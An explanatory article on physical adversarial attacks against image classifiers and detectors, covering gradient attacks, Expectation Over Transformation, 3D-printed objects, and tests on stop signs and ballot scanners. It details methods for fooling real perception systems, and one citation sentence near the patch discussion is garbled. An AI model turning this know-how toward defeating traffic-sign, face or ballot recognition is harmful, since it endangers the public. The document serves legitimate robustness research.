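# Physical adversarial objects: 3D-printed attacks on image classifiers

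## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

A physical adversarial object is a real object with colours or a shape altered to make an image classifier mislabel it from many viewpoints, while people still recognise it. The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). A standard classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles.

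An image classifier is a model that takes an image and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. Google's Inception v3, the classifier that mislabelled the turtle, uses the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. The labels are fine-grained, with five for different kinds of turtle. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the model's top choice is right 78% of the time.

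For this model a photograph is a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. That makes 268,203 numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. The constants in those layers, called weights, come from training. At the end stand 1,000 scores, the logits, one for each label, and a last step called the softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

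$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ is a label. The probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "rifle" can rise only if the total probability of the other labels falls. Even if a picture contains both a turtle and a rifle, the classifier picks only one label as the most likely.

### Following the gradient to a wrong label

During training, an algorithm runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. It then calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the algorithm uses to shift the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

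*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as holding the weights fixed and optimising over the input instead. The gradient then has one entry for each of the 268,203 numbers in the image, and the usual training software computes them all in one backward pass through the network. If the entry for a pixel's green value is positive for "rifle", making that pixel slightly greener makes "rifle" slightly more probable. The attacker finds the direction that makes the wrong label more probable and gives the picture "a little push" that way, in the words of OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017).

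With no limit on the pushing, the attacker could simply replace the turtle with a rifle. So attacks come with a perturbation budget, a cap on the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered input and the original. Athalye and colleagues write the standard problem like this:

$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y_t\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p<\epsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d$$

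The original image is $x$, the altered one is $x'$, the label the attacker wants is $y_t$, and the budget is $\epsilon$. The image has $d$ values, and the last condition keeps each of them within the valid range for an image. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance. With $p=\infty$, no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two images, so a few values may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

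Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* attacks the same Inception v3 network. It starts with a photograph of a cat and aims for the label "guacamole", changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, or two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, clips any value outside the limit back to it, and repeats. Converting the printed losses to probabilities gives "guacamole" about 1.5% after ten rounds, 56% after twenty, 97% after thirty and 99% after a hundred, though the picture still looks like the same cat.

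In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why such small changes can fool a classifier. The model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only $\epsilon$. With 268,203 inputs and $\epsilon = 2/255$, the total rises by about $2{,}100m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why it seldom fools a classifier. If each input moved up or down at random and every weight had size $m$, the total would typically change by about $4m$.

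Goodfellow and colleagues claim that although a deep network is not one big sum, it behaves linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply. They support this claim with an attack that treats the network as linear over those distances.

### One step, many steps, or the smallest change

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is a one-step attack: it moves every value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. With $L$ for the loss, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a version that flees the true label $y$ and a version that heads for a target:

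$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\qquad\text{or}\qquad x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y_t))$$

An iterative attack takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and clipping the result to keep it within the budget. The common form is projected gradient descent, which produced the guacamole cat. An optimisation-based attack, in the narrower sense, has no fixed budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the L-BFGS attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that yields the target label. The Carlini-Wagner attack combines the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack into one score.

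Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared one-step and iterative attacks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest limits on how much each pixel could change, but raising the limit had almost no further effect until it reached 32 brightness levels. An iterative attack aimed at the label the classifier rated least likely caused it to misclassify most images at small limits. This attack recomputes the gradient at each step, which would give it no advantage if the network were linear across the allowed range of changes. Linearity therefore explains why adversarial examples exist, but only approximately where the most effective ones lie.

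### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong label, such as "rifle" for the turtle, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of sled dog labeled as another, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. Tables should therefore list success rates for the two kinds in separate columns.

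In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST includes the training data in this knowledge, while Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, include only the architecture and weights, which are enough to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Hiding the gradient offers limited protection, because the attacker can train a surrogate model on those outputs and attack the surrogate instead. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the hidden model too, a property called transfer. Athalye and colleagues used white-box attacks.

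All of this concerns classifiers. A detector is a different kind of model that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box round each and labels each box. NIST considers detectors harder to attack because the attacker has to corrupt the output for many boxes of different sizes at once. A detector can fail by giving an object the wrong label, missing it or reporting one that does not exist.

In computer graphics, a 3D model consists of a shape, which is its geometry, and a texture, which is the colour pattern wrapped round its surface. Athalye and colleagues kept the turtle's shape fixed and optimised its texture. In the formula above, $x$ then stands for a texture, but the classifier receives only photographs of the textured object.

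### Four things that are easy to confuse

The guacamole cat is a *digital adversarial image*. The attacker sets every value in the image file, and the classifier receives exactly those values. This suits an attacker who can submit files to the model, for instance by uploading them.

A *printed adversarial image* is made by printing the file and photographing the sheet. The printer, the light and the camera all change the pixel values before they reach the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues did this with an office printer and a phone held roughly straight above the page, and many of the images still fooled the classifier. The sheet, however, is a flat picture of an object, with no back or sides.

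An *adversarial patch* is conspicuous. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a round, garish sticker to make a classifier output "toaster" in any scene. The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed the sticker on the table. A patch doesn't have to resemble anything, so the constraints on it are its size and position, and its maker can design it without knowing what else will be in view.

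An *adversarial object* has a pattern on its own surface that makes a classifier mislabel it. The attack has to keep working as the camera moves around the object, which is a harder requirement than for a printed page. An adversarial patch is a different case, because a sticker that makes a classifier overlook a banana is not evidence that anyone can disguise the banana itself.

NIST describes two well-known attacks: black and white stickers that make a road sign unreadable to a classifier, and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. Like a patch, both make large changes to a small region, but each is designed for one sign or one face. Guo and colleagues group patches, spectacle frames and 3D textures together as "physically realizable attacks". This grouping is reasonable for a survey, but readers have to check which kind of attack a given result is about.

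### Two hard cases

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, remark that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example, and they adopt a broad one as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, add that the input must still resemble a valid one to a human. Both definitions include the attacker's intent, so they exclude an ordinary object that a classifier gets wrong in an odd pose. Both also require an error, so someone has to specify the correct answer.

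Suppose someone glues a photograph of a rifle to an ordinary turtle. If the photograph is large enough, a classifier may well label the image "rifle", and the broad definition of an adversarial example seems to include this case. But that label is arguably not wrong, because the classifier can give only one label and "rifle" fairly describes part of the image. A person listing the contents would mention the rifle too. An object detector could correctly label the turtle and the rifle in separate boxes.

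The same complaint partly hits patches. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* makes it in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019)

An adversarial patch works partly because it puts a high-confidence "deep net toaster" into a picture that can have only one label. The patch need not look like a toaster to people, whereas the glued photograph does look like a rifle. As a control similar to the glued photograph, Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images. It did far worse than the optimised patches, so an optimised pattern has an effect that a plain picture of the target lacks.

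A workable test for an adversarial object is to show people only what the attacker added. If they name the target label, the object is not adversarial, because the classifier has correctly reported what was added. This rules out a turtle with a rifle glued to it. The 3D-printed turtle counts as adversarial because its recoloured shell does not depict a rifle.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an attack counts only if every human judge agrees on what the image shows, and ambiguous images are invalid. If someone repainted the turtle a little more each time until people hesitated as well, a single dissenting judge would be enough to disqualify it.

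Keeping alterations within a small budget does not guarantee that people will still classify an image correctly, which is a reason to keep using human judges. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs and showed each for a fifth of a second to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose among nine animal categories, including turtle. Alterations computed from a standard network barely affected their answers. Alterations of the same size, computed from networks that had trained on adversarial examples, changed about 90% of the answers. When the alteration was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The budget was a straight-line distance of 30 across 150,528 values, or roughly 0.08 per value on a scale from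 0 to 1. That is about ten times what was needed for the guacamole cat, but well short of the usual distance between two unrelated photographs.

The experiment used flat pictures shown briefly, so its results may not carry over to someone holding a repainted turtle, who can also feel its shell. It does show that changes within the same numerical budget can alter people's answers or leave them the same, depending on which network guided the changes. The budget is therefore sometimes a poor proxy for human judgement.

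The unanimity rule may be too strict for targeted attacks, where it seems enough that no judge would accept the target label. If judges were split between "turtle" and "some sort of painted toy" but none thought of a rifle, "rifle" would still be an error. An untargeted attack does need agreement because, without a target label, the classifier's error can only be judged against a settled right answer.

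## Why ordinary adversarial images fail in front of a camera

Printing and photographing an adversarial image changes its pixel values, and fairly mild changes can undo the attack. A network labelled an adversarial image of a cat "guacamole" until Athalye rotated the image by 22.5 degrees. According to labsix's *physical objects that fool neural nets*, zoom and camera noise can also undo an attack.

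### What a small shift does to a perturbation

The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the total rises by $\epsilon m n$ if each of $n$ small changes matches the sign of its weight, explains much of this. Suppose that every weight has size $m$ and that a disturbance leaves only a fraction $q$ of the changes with the matching sign. The total then rises by

$$\epsilon m n\,(2q-1)$$

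The attack loses half its effect when a quarter of the perturbation's signs are wrong and practically all of it when half are wrong, but the picture still shows the cat.

A small misalignment is enough to get the perturbation's signs wrong. If the perturbation alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ along a row of pixels, and the camera's pixels sit a fraction $s$ of a pixel to one side of the printed ones, each camera pixel mixes two neighbouring values and records $(1-s)\epsilon - s\epsilon = (1-2s)\epsilon$. A shift of a quarter of a pixel halves the pattern, and a shift of half a pixel removes it. If the perturbation instead keeps the same sign for twenty pixels in a row, the shift changes only the values where the sign changes.

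Blur also averages neighbouring values, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Moving the camera back has a similar effect. If one camera pixel covers a three-by-three block of a checkerboard whose cells alternate between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, five cells of one sign nearly cancel four of the other, leaving an average of magnitude $\epsilon/9$.

All of these changes affect the object too, but the classifier has had practice with those. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, argue that a network's score is roughly linear close to an image it recognises, so after a crop $T$ the score splits into one term for the object and another for the perturbation $\delta$:

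$$f(T(x+\delta))\approx w\cdot T(x)+w\cdot T(\delta)$$

Training images show objects at many sizes and positions, so the network's response to an object changes little when its size or position changes. But training doesn't teach the network to respond to a shifted or enlarged perturbation as it did to the original.

The test covered three ImageNet networks and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. Perturbations just large enough to cause an error cut accuracy to about 1% or less. Cropping the altered images to the object restored accuracy to between 78% and 83%, compared with 78% to 87% for unaltered images. These perturbations were easy to defeat because even a slight weakening could make them fail. With perturbations of a fixed size, at or near the limit of what people notice, cropping recovered only 30 to 40 percentage points.

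The object term is also less stable than this account suggests. Azulay and Weiss (2018) report in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that slightly shifting or rescaling an image can drastically change a network's output, even when the image has not been attacked. They trace this partly to network designs that ignore the sampling theorem, which specifies how finely a pattern must be sampled to capture it without distortion. They also find that networks learn to tolerate shifts only in images very similar to typical training images. Perturbations look very different from those images, so this finding supports the second half of Luo and colleagues' argument, but the instability on unattacked images weakens the first half.

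### Measuring the loss

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after some transformation $T$. Let $C(X,y)$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $X$ as $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\overline{C}=1-C$. For $n$ images $X^k$ with true labels $y^k$ and altered versions $X^k_{adv}$,

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)}$$

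The denominator is the number of images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. The numerator is the number of those images that it gets right again after the transformation.

The formula does not account for the attacker's target. If the classifier labels the altered cat picture "guacamole" but labels a photograph of it "pillow", the example counts as having survived, even though an attack targeting "guacamole" has failed. The formula also counts errors that the camera would have caused anyway as successes for the attack, so the rate should be reported with the classifier's accuracy on photographs of unaltered pictures.

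Kurakin and colleagues tested 102 images per condition using an office printer and a phone. They printed clean and altered versions and photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to find the page, straighten it and cut out every picture at its original size. They discarded any photograph in which the program missed a corner, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

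The table gives their results with a limit of 16 brightness levels, counting only the classifier's top choice. The first three columns of figures are accuracies on randomly chosen images.

| Attack | Altered, as files | Altered, photographed | Clean, photographed | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
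| Iterative, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks rank in the opposite order once the images are photographed. The attack aimed at the least likely label made the classifier get almost every image wrong when it received files, but in photographs it lowered accuracy by only 11 points compared with clean pictures, while the one-step attack lowered it by 43. The 12.5% figure is based on only about 50 images, since the others were either misclassified from the start or never fooled the classifier, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too wide for that to matter much.

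Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each attack changes the pixel values. A one-step attack changes every value by the full 16 levels allowed, while an iterative attack repeatedly adjusts the values to one another, often leaving some well inside the limit. These adjustments, which they call "co-adaptations", depend on precise relations among many pixel values, and a camera disturbs all of those values at once. The untargeted iterative attack has the same aim as the one-step attack but still loses over three times as many examples, so the small steps alone seem to account for much of the fragility.

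Adversarial images are more likely to stop working in front of a camera when the perturbation limit is smaller. When the limit fell from 16 levels to 2, the destruction rate of the one-step attack rose from 12.5% to 61.1%.

### Why picking the best examples backfired

An attacker with access to the model can check each image before printing it and keep only the ones that work best. Kurakin and colleagues imitated this by selecting images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong with at least 80% confidence when altered. This helped the one-step attack but made both iterative attacks less durable.

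One-step and iterative attacks reach high confidence in different ways. A one-step attack does no fine-tuning, so a very confident error suggests that the step moved the image well past the point where the label changes. An iterative attack can reach high confidence by fitting its changes ever more closely to one exact grid of pixels. Choosing its most confident results therefore favours the most closely fitted images, which may fail when a camera alters the pixels.

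Some of the rise may occur because preselected pictures are easier to recognise, since an easy picture is more likely to regain its right label whatever the attack did. With the least-likely-label attack, the classifier was right on 95.8% of photographs of the clean preselected pictures, against 71.1% for the random ones. Part of that difference is automatic, though, because preselection removes pictures that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

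Kurakin and colleagues also used software to apply one transformation at a time to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from either untargeted attack and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples made by iterative methods. This fits the arithmetic above, because brightening an image shifts all its pixel values together and largely preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels.

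### The same test on ballot papers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment with a scanner in place of a phone. Its classifiers decide whether the oval beside a candidate's name is blank or filled, and the imagined attacker controls the ballot printer. The researchers altered 500 blank ovals for each of six classifiers, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. Fed in as files, all the altered images fooled the classifier they were made for. After printing and scanning, accuracy on them ranged from 0% for a linear model to 100% for two convolutional networks. A transformer called CaiT scored 13.6%.

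Part of the loss comes from laser printers, which have only black toner and imitate grey with patterns of dots, a technique called dithering. This makes a faint pattern of greys hard to reproduce. Mahmood and colleagues also attribute the loss to misalignment in the scanner and changes in intensity. Their pipeline cleaned each scan with a noise-removing network before classifying it, and the attack did not account for that step.

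Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 altered ovals. Against two of their four classifiers, an attack that limited the change to each pixel always worked digitally but never worked after printing and scanning. The best printed attack against three of the four instead limited the sum of all changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Larger changes may survive printing more easily, but that can't be the whole explanation. None of three standard measures of similarity between the printed and digital perturbations tracked success, and the printer reproduced the most successful kind of perturbation rather badly, judged by average pixel error. Success seems to depend on whether the part of the perturbation that the classifier responds to survives, and a general measure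 of similarity doesn't isolate that part.

Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* that printing weakens black-box attacks even more than white-box attacks. Against CaiT, printing raised the classifier's accuracy by 39.6 points under one black-box attack and by 4 points under a white-box attack. But that white-box attack survived printing best against CaiT. Against ResNet-20, one of the two classifiers where Kamal and colleagues saw it fail completely after printing, printing could hardly weaken a black-box attack more.

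One of Acharya and colleagues' attacks did better on paper than its digital counterpart did on files against six of eight classifiers. It used a surrogate model trained on scanned ovals and a limit on the sum of all changes to the image. With other kinds of limit, the same approach mostly did worse on paper than on files, so accounting for the printer is at best part of the explanation.

### Stop signs at two distances

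In all these tests, the paper lay flat and software returned the image to its original position before passing it to the classifier. That removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which a car approaching a road sign can't avoid. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) tested a detector called YOLO without this correction.

Lu and colleagues cropped stop signs from photographs taken out of a car window and altered them with three attacks. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the sheets are smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The one-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels, about three times the largest limit in Kurakin and colleagues' print test. The attacks targeted YOLO for 100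 signs and a separate traffic-sign classifier for another 30. Lu and colleagues also tested the photographs of those 30 signs on YOLO, so the lower half of this table measures how well the attacks transfer to it.

| Model attacked | Attack | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | One-step | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
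| Classifier | One-step | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues stress the second row, where the iterative attack works fairly well from close up and hardly at all from further away. The underlying counts make this difference less impressive. YOLO found 65 of the 100 unaltered signs at 0.5 metres but only 28 at 1.5 metres, and the percentages are consistent with a calculation that includes only those signs. On that basis, the destruction rate rose from 21 signs out of 65 to 24 out of 28. But the number of iteratively altered signs that YOLO found barely changed, from 29 to 27. YOLO found fewer of the unaltered signs from further away, which left fewer signs for the attack to hide.

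In the fourth row, the one-step perturbations made for the classifier worked better from further away, which is evidence against a simple rule that distance defeats attacks. Lu and colleagues suggest that these perturbations were coarser, so the camera could still resolve them at 1.5 metres. They conclude that a perturbation works best at some particular distance and less well at others, which would follow from the averaging argument. The evidence is very thin, though, because YOLO found only nine of the unaltered signs in this group at 1.5 metres, and the 22% is two of those nine.

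They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argue that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames to ignore the occasional error.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have been weaker than it could have been. They tried to push all of YOLO's output towards zero, including the box coordinates, when they needed only to lower the score for "stop sign". Their claim is also narrower than their title. They tested existing attacks, none designed to work from several distances, and they ask whether anyone could construct an example that is adversarial from many or most viewpoints. If not, they write, adversarial examples might be "reduced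 to a curiosity with little practical impact".

### OpenAI's reply

*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post for OpenAI dated 17 July 2017, began by confirming that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A perturbation made Inception v3 label a picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat".

On an image 299 pixels wide, that zoom moves the edges outwards by 0.3 of a pixel and leaves the centre in place. If the software uses linear interpolation, it removes about half the strength of a perfect checkerboard, averaged over the picture, and less of any coarser pattern. So much of the perturbation probably remained when the label changed back. Either the attack depended on very exact pixel values or the network itself was close to changing its output, and the findings of Azulay and Weiss make the second possibility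 hard to rule out.

Athalye then optimised the perturbation over many random rescalings of the picture. The resulting image kept its wrong label at every size in the chosen range, even though he had altered only the pixels showing the cat. When he added random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation, the new image kept its wrong label under those changes too.

In a follow-up paper a week later, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. When they optimised for zooms of exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the image worked at those five settings and failed in between, because it was fitted to five exact pixel grids, as an ordinary adversarial image is fitted to one. The image worked across the whole range only when they optimised over random zooms.

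This answers Lu and colleagues' question for a classifier by showing that one picture can be adversarial under a wide range of views. It doesn't contradict their measurements, since Athalye also found that ordinary adversarial examples fail. He told the news site Quartz that his team had reproduced the result "in a sense" and then wondered whether a determined attacker could get round it. Ian Goodfellow read Lu and colleagues' data differently from the start, and told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The figures at 0.5 metres support him, since YOLO found 65 unaltered signs and only 29 iteratively altered ones.

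The reply did little to challenge the claim about cars. Athalye and colleagues checked printed copies with a phone from several distances and angles, but showed the results in a video without giving a success rate. They also attacked a classifier, whereas Lu and colleagues had tested a detector. Whether robust perturbations could also fool detectors became a separate dispute.

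## Expectation Over Transformation: optimising over many views at once

The random zooms used to make Athalye's robust cat picture are one case of a general method, which Athalye and colleagues call Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). The attacker decides in advance how a picture may change before it reaches the classifier, then searches for a version that gets the target label on average over those changes.

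### The objective

The attacker begins by choosing a transformation distribution $T$, which is a range of possible changes with a probability for each. One draw $t$ from it might rotate the picture by seven degrees, enlarge it by a tenth and darken it slightly. If $x'$ is the altered picture, the classifier receives $t(x')$. The attacker then looks for the $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert_2\big]$$

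As before, $x$ is the original and $y_t$ is the target label. The subscript in $y_t$ is unrelated to the draw $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over draws.

The first term is the average log-probability of the target label. The logarithm gives extra weight to views where the attack does badly, so raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 in one view counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 in another. The second term is the average visible difference between the altered picture and the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much success the attacker will sacrifice to reduce this difference.

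The program applies the same transformation to both pictures before comparing them, because people also see the transformed version. For a flat picture this makes little difference, since rotating the picture rotates the perturbation with it. It matters more when $x$ is the texture of a 3D object and $t$ renders the object from some angle, because a change on the far side is invisible, while a small area of texture may fill much of the view.

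LAB is a colour space with one number for lightness, one for green against red and one for blue against yellow. Straight-line distance in LAB roughly matches the difference people see, and does so more closely than distance in red, green and blue (RGB) values. For example, raising all three RGB values of a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 148 gives a slightly lighter grey, about 8 units away in LAB. Raising green by 20 and lowering red and blue by 20 is an equally large change in RGB, but it tints the pixel green and moves it about 28 units in LAB.

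The first version of the method, from July 2017, had no such penalty. It capped the change to each value in the image file at 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. Clipping enforces this cap, but an average distance over infinitely many views has no equally simple correction, so a penalty is more convenient.

### Sampling the gradient

$T$ usually contains infinitely many transformations, so nobody can compute these averages exactly. Sampling gets round the problem, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

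$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log P(y_t\mid t_i(x'))$$

At each iteration, the program draws $n$ new transformations, applies each one to the current picture and runs the results through the classifier. It then backpropagates through the network and each transformation to the pixels of the untransformed picture, which requires the transformations to be differentiable. Rotation is differentiable because each pixel of a rotated picture is a weighted average of a few pixels of the original. The program averages the $n$ gradients, adds the gradient of the penalty, takes a small step and clips the pixel values to the valid range.

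A few draws per step are enough. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses eight, for up to 5,000 steps. Eight draws estimate the average only roughly, but the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel. Making new draws at each step also prevents the overfitting that Athalye and colleagues saw with five fixed zoom levels.

### Two pixels and two views

A toy example shows why robustness makes an attack more expensive. Suppose a picture has two pixels, which the attacker changes by $a$ and $b$, and a camera photographs it from two positions. The target label's score rises by

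$$3a-2b\ \text{ in view 1},\qquad -2a+3b\ \text{ in view 2,}$$

and the classifier outputs the target label in a view if the rise there is more than 0.8.

An attacker who considers only view 1 makes $a$ positive and $b$ negative. If both changes are just over 0.16 in size, the target's score rises by just over $3(0.16)+2(0.16)=0.8$, and the attack works. In view 2, the same changes lower the score by just over 0.8.

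EOT averages the two gradients, $(3,-2)$ and $(-2,3)$, to get $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so both pixels should go up. If $a=b$, the score rises by exactly $a$ in each view, so the attack fools the classifier in both views once $a$ and $b$ are just over 0.8. That is five times the change that was enough for view 1 alone. No smaller change works, because adding the two requirements gives $a+b>1.6$, so at least one of $a$ and $b$ must exceed 0.8.

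With a budget of 0.5 per pixel, EOT would still give $a=b$, which raises the score by 0.5 in each view but doesn't fool the classifier in either. The one-view attack would easily fool it in view 1. Because EOT maximises an average score, an attacker with too small a budget can succeed in fewer views than with an ordinary attack.

For some sets of views, no perturbation budget is large enough. Suppose a third camera position changes the target's score by $-a-b$. Fooling the classifier from that position requires $a+b<-0.8$, but fooling it from the first two requires $a+b>1.6$.

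The factor of five is specific to this example and does not generalise to real pictures. A real picture has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, so an attacker has many more ways to find changes that help in every view.

### The test on 1,000 pictures

In their main test on flat images, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images to fool Inception v3, then applied 1,000 random transformations to each result. Each transformation scaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted its brightness by up to 0.05, added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and placed it anywhere that kept it in the frame. They drew each setting uniformly from its range.

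Adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier gave the target label, averaged 96.4% across images, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. With a thousand draws per image, each image's rate is accurate to within about one percentage point, so most of the spread comes from real differences between images. The transformation ranges include the 22.5-degree rotation that was enough to stop the classifier from labelling the cat as guacamole.

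Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes a pixel by around 25 brightness levels, about twice the perturbation that the July version of the method allowed. A perturbation can survive this noise because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

The test transformations came from the same distribution as those used in the optimisation, so the 96.4% measures how well the optimisation worked within the chosen range. It is not evidence about transformations outside that range, such as a rotation of 40 degrees.

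### How wide to make the distribution

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside $T$. Widening $T$ covers more views, but they found that it generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, making a picture robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes less change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. For some choices of $T$, an attack is impossible. Their example is a $T$ that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would leave no trace of the attack or the picture.

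Attackers have optimised over very different ranges of transformations. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on patches for traffic signs, uses modest ranges of rotation and size, while *Vision Transformers* (2025), on patches against a newer design of image network, lets the patch shrink to a quarter of its size. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), on driving systems built around models that process images and text together, lists only small shifts and changes of light. The table compares the ranges in the first two papers with the others.

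| Attack | Rotation | Scale | Brightness | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat pictures | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 | ±0.05 | Noise, any position in frame |
| *The Outline of Deception* | ±15° | 0.9 to 1.1 | ×0.8 to 1.2 | Contrast |
| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 | ±0.1 | Shear, contrast, noise |
| *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* | None listed | None listed | ×0.9 to 1.1 | Shifts of ±5 pixels, contrast |
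| Yuan and Zhang | ±20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | ×0.75 to 1.25 | Shifts of up to 12 pixels, blur, noise, compression |

All five attacks use EOT, but that alone indicates little about how robust they are. A patch beside a road becomes several times larger in the camera's image as a car approaches, and a range of five pixels in each direction is far too small to cover that change.

Yuan and Zhang measured how much a wider $T$ helps. They reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached patches to objects in the reconstructions and rendered them from many camera positions. Patches made without EOT almost never worked from views other than the one they were designed for. Weak EOT helped slightly and strong EOT helped a great deal, but strengthening the transformations further brought no consistent gain.

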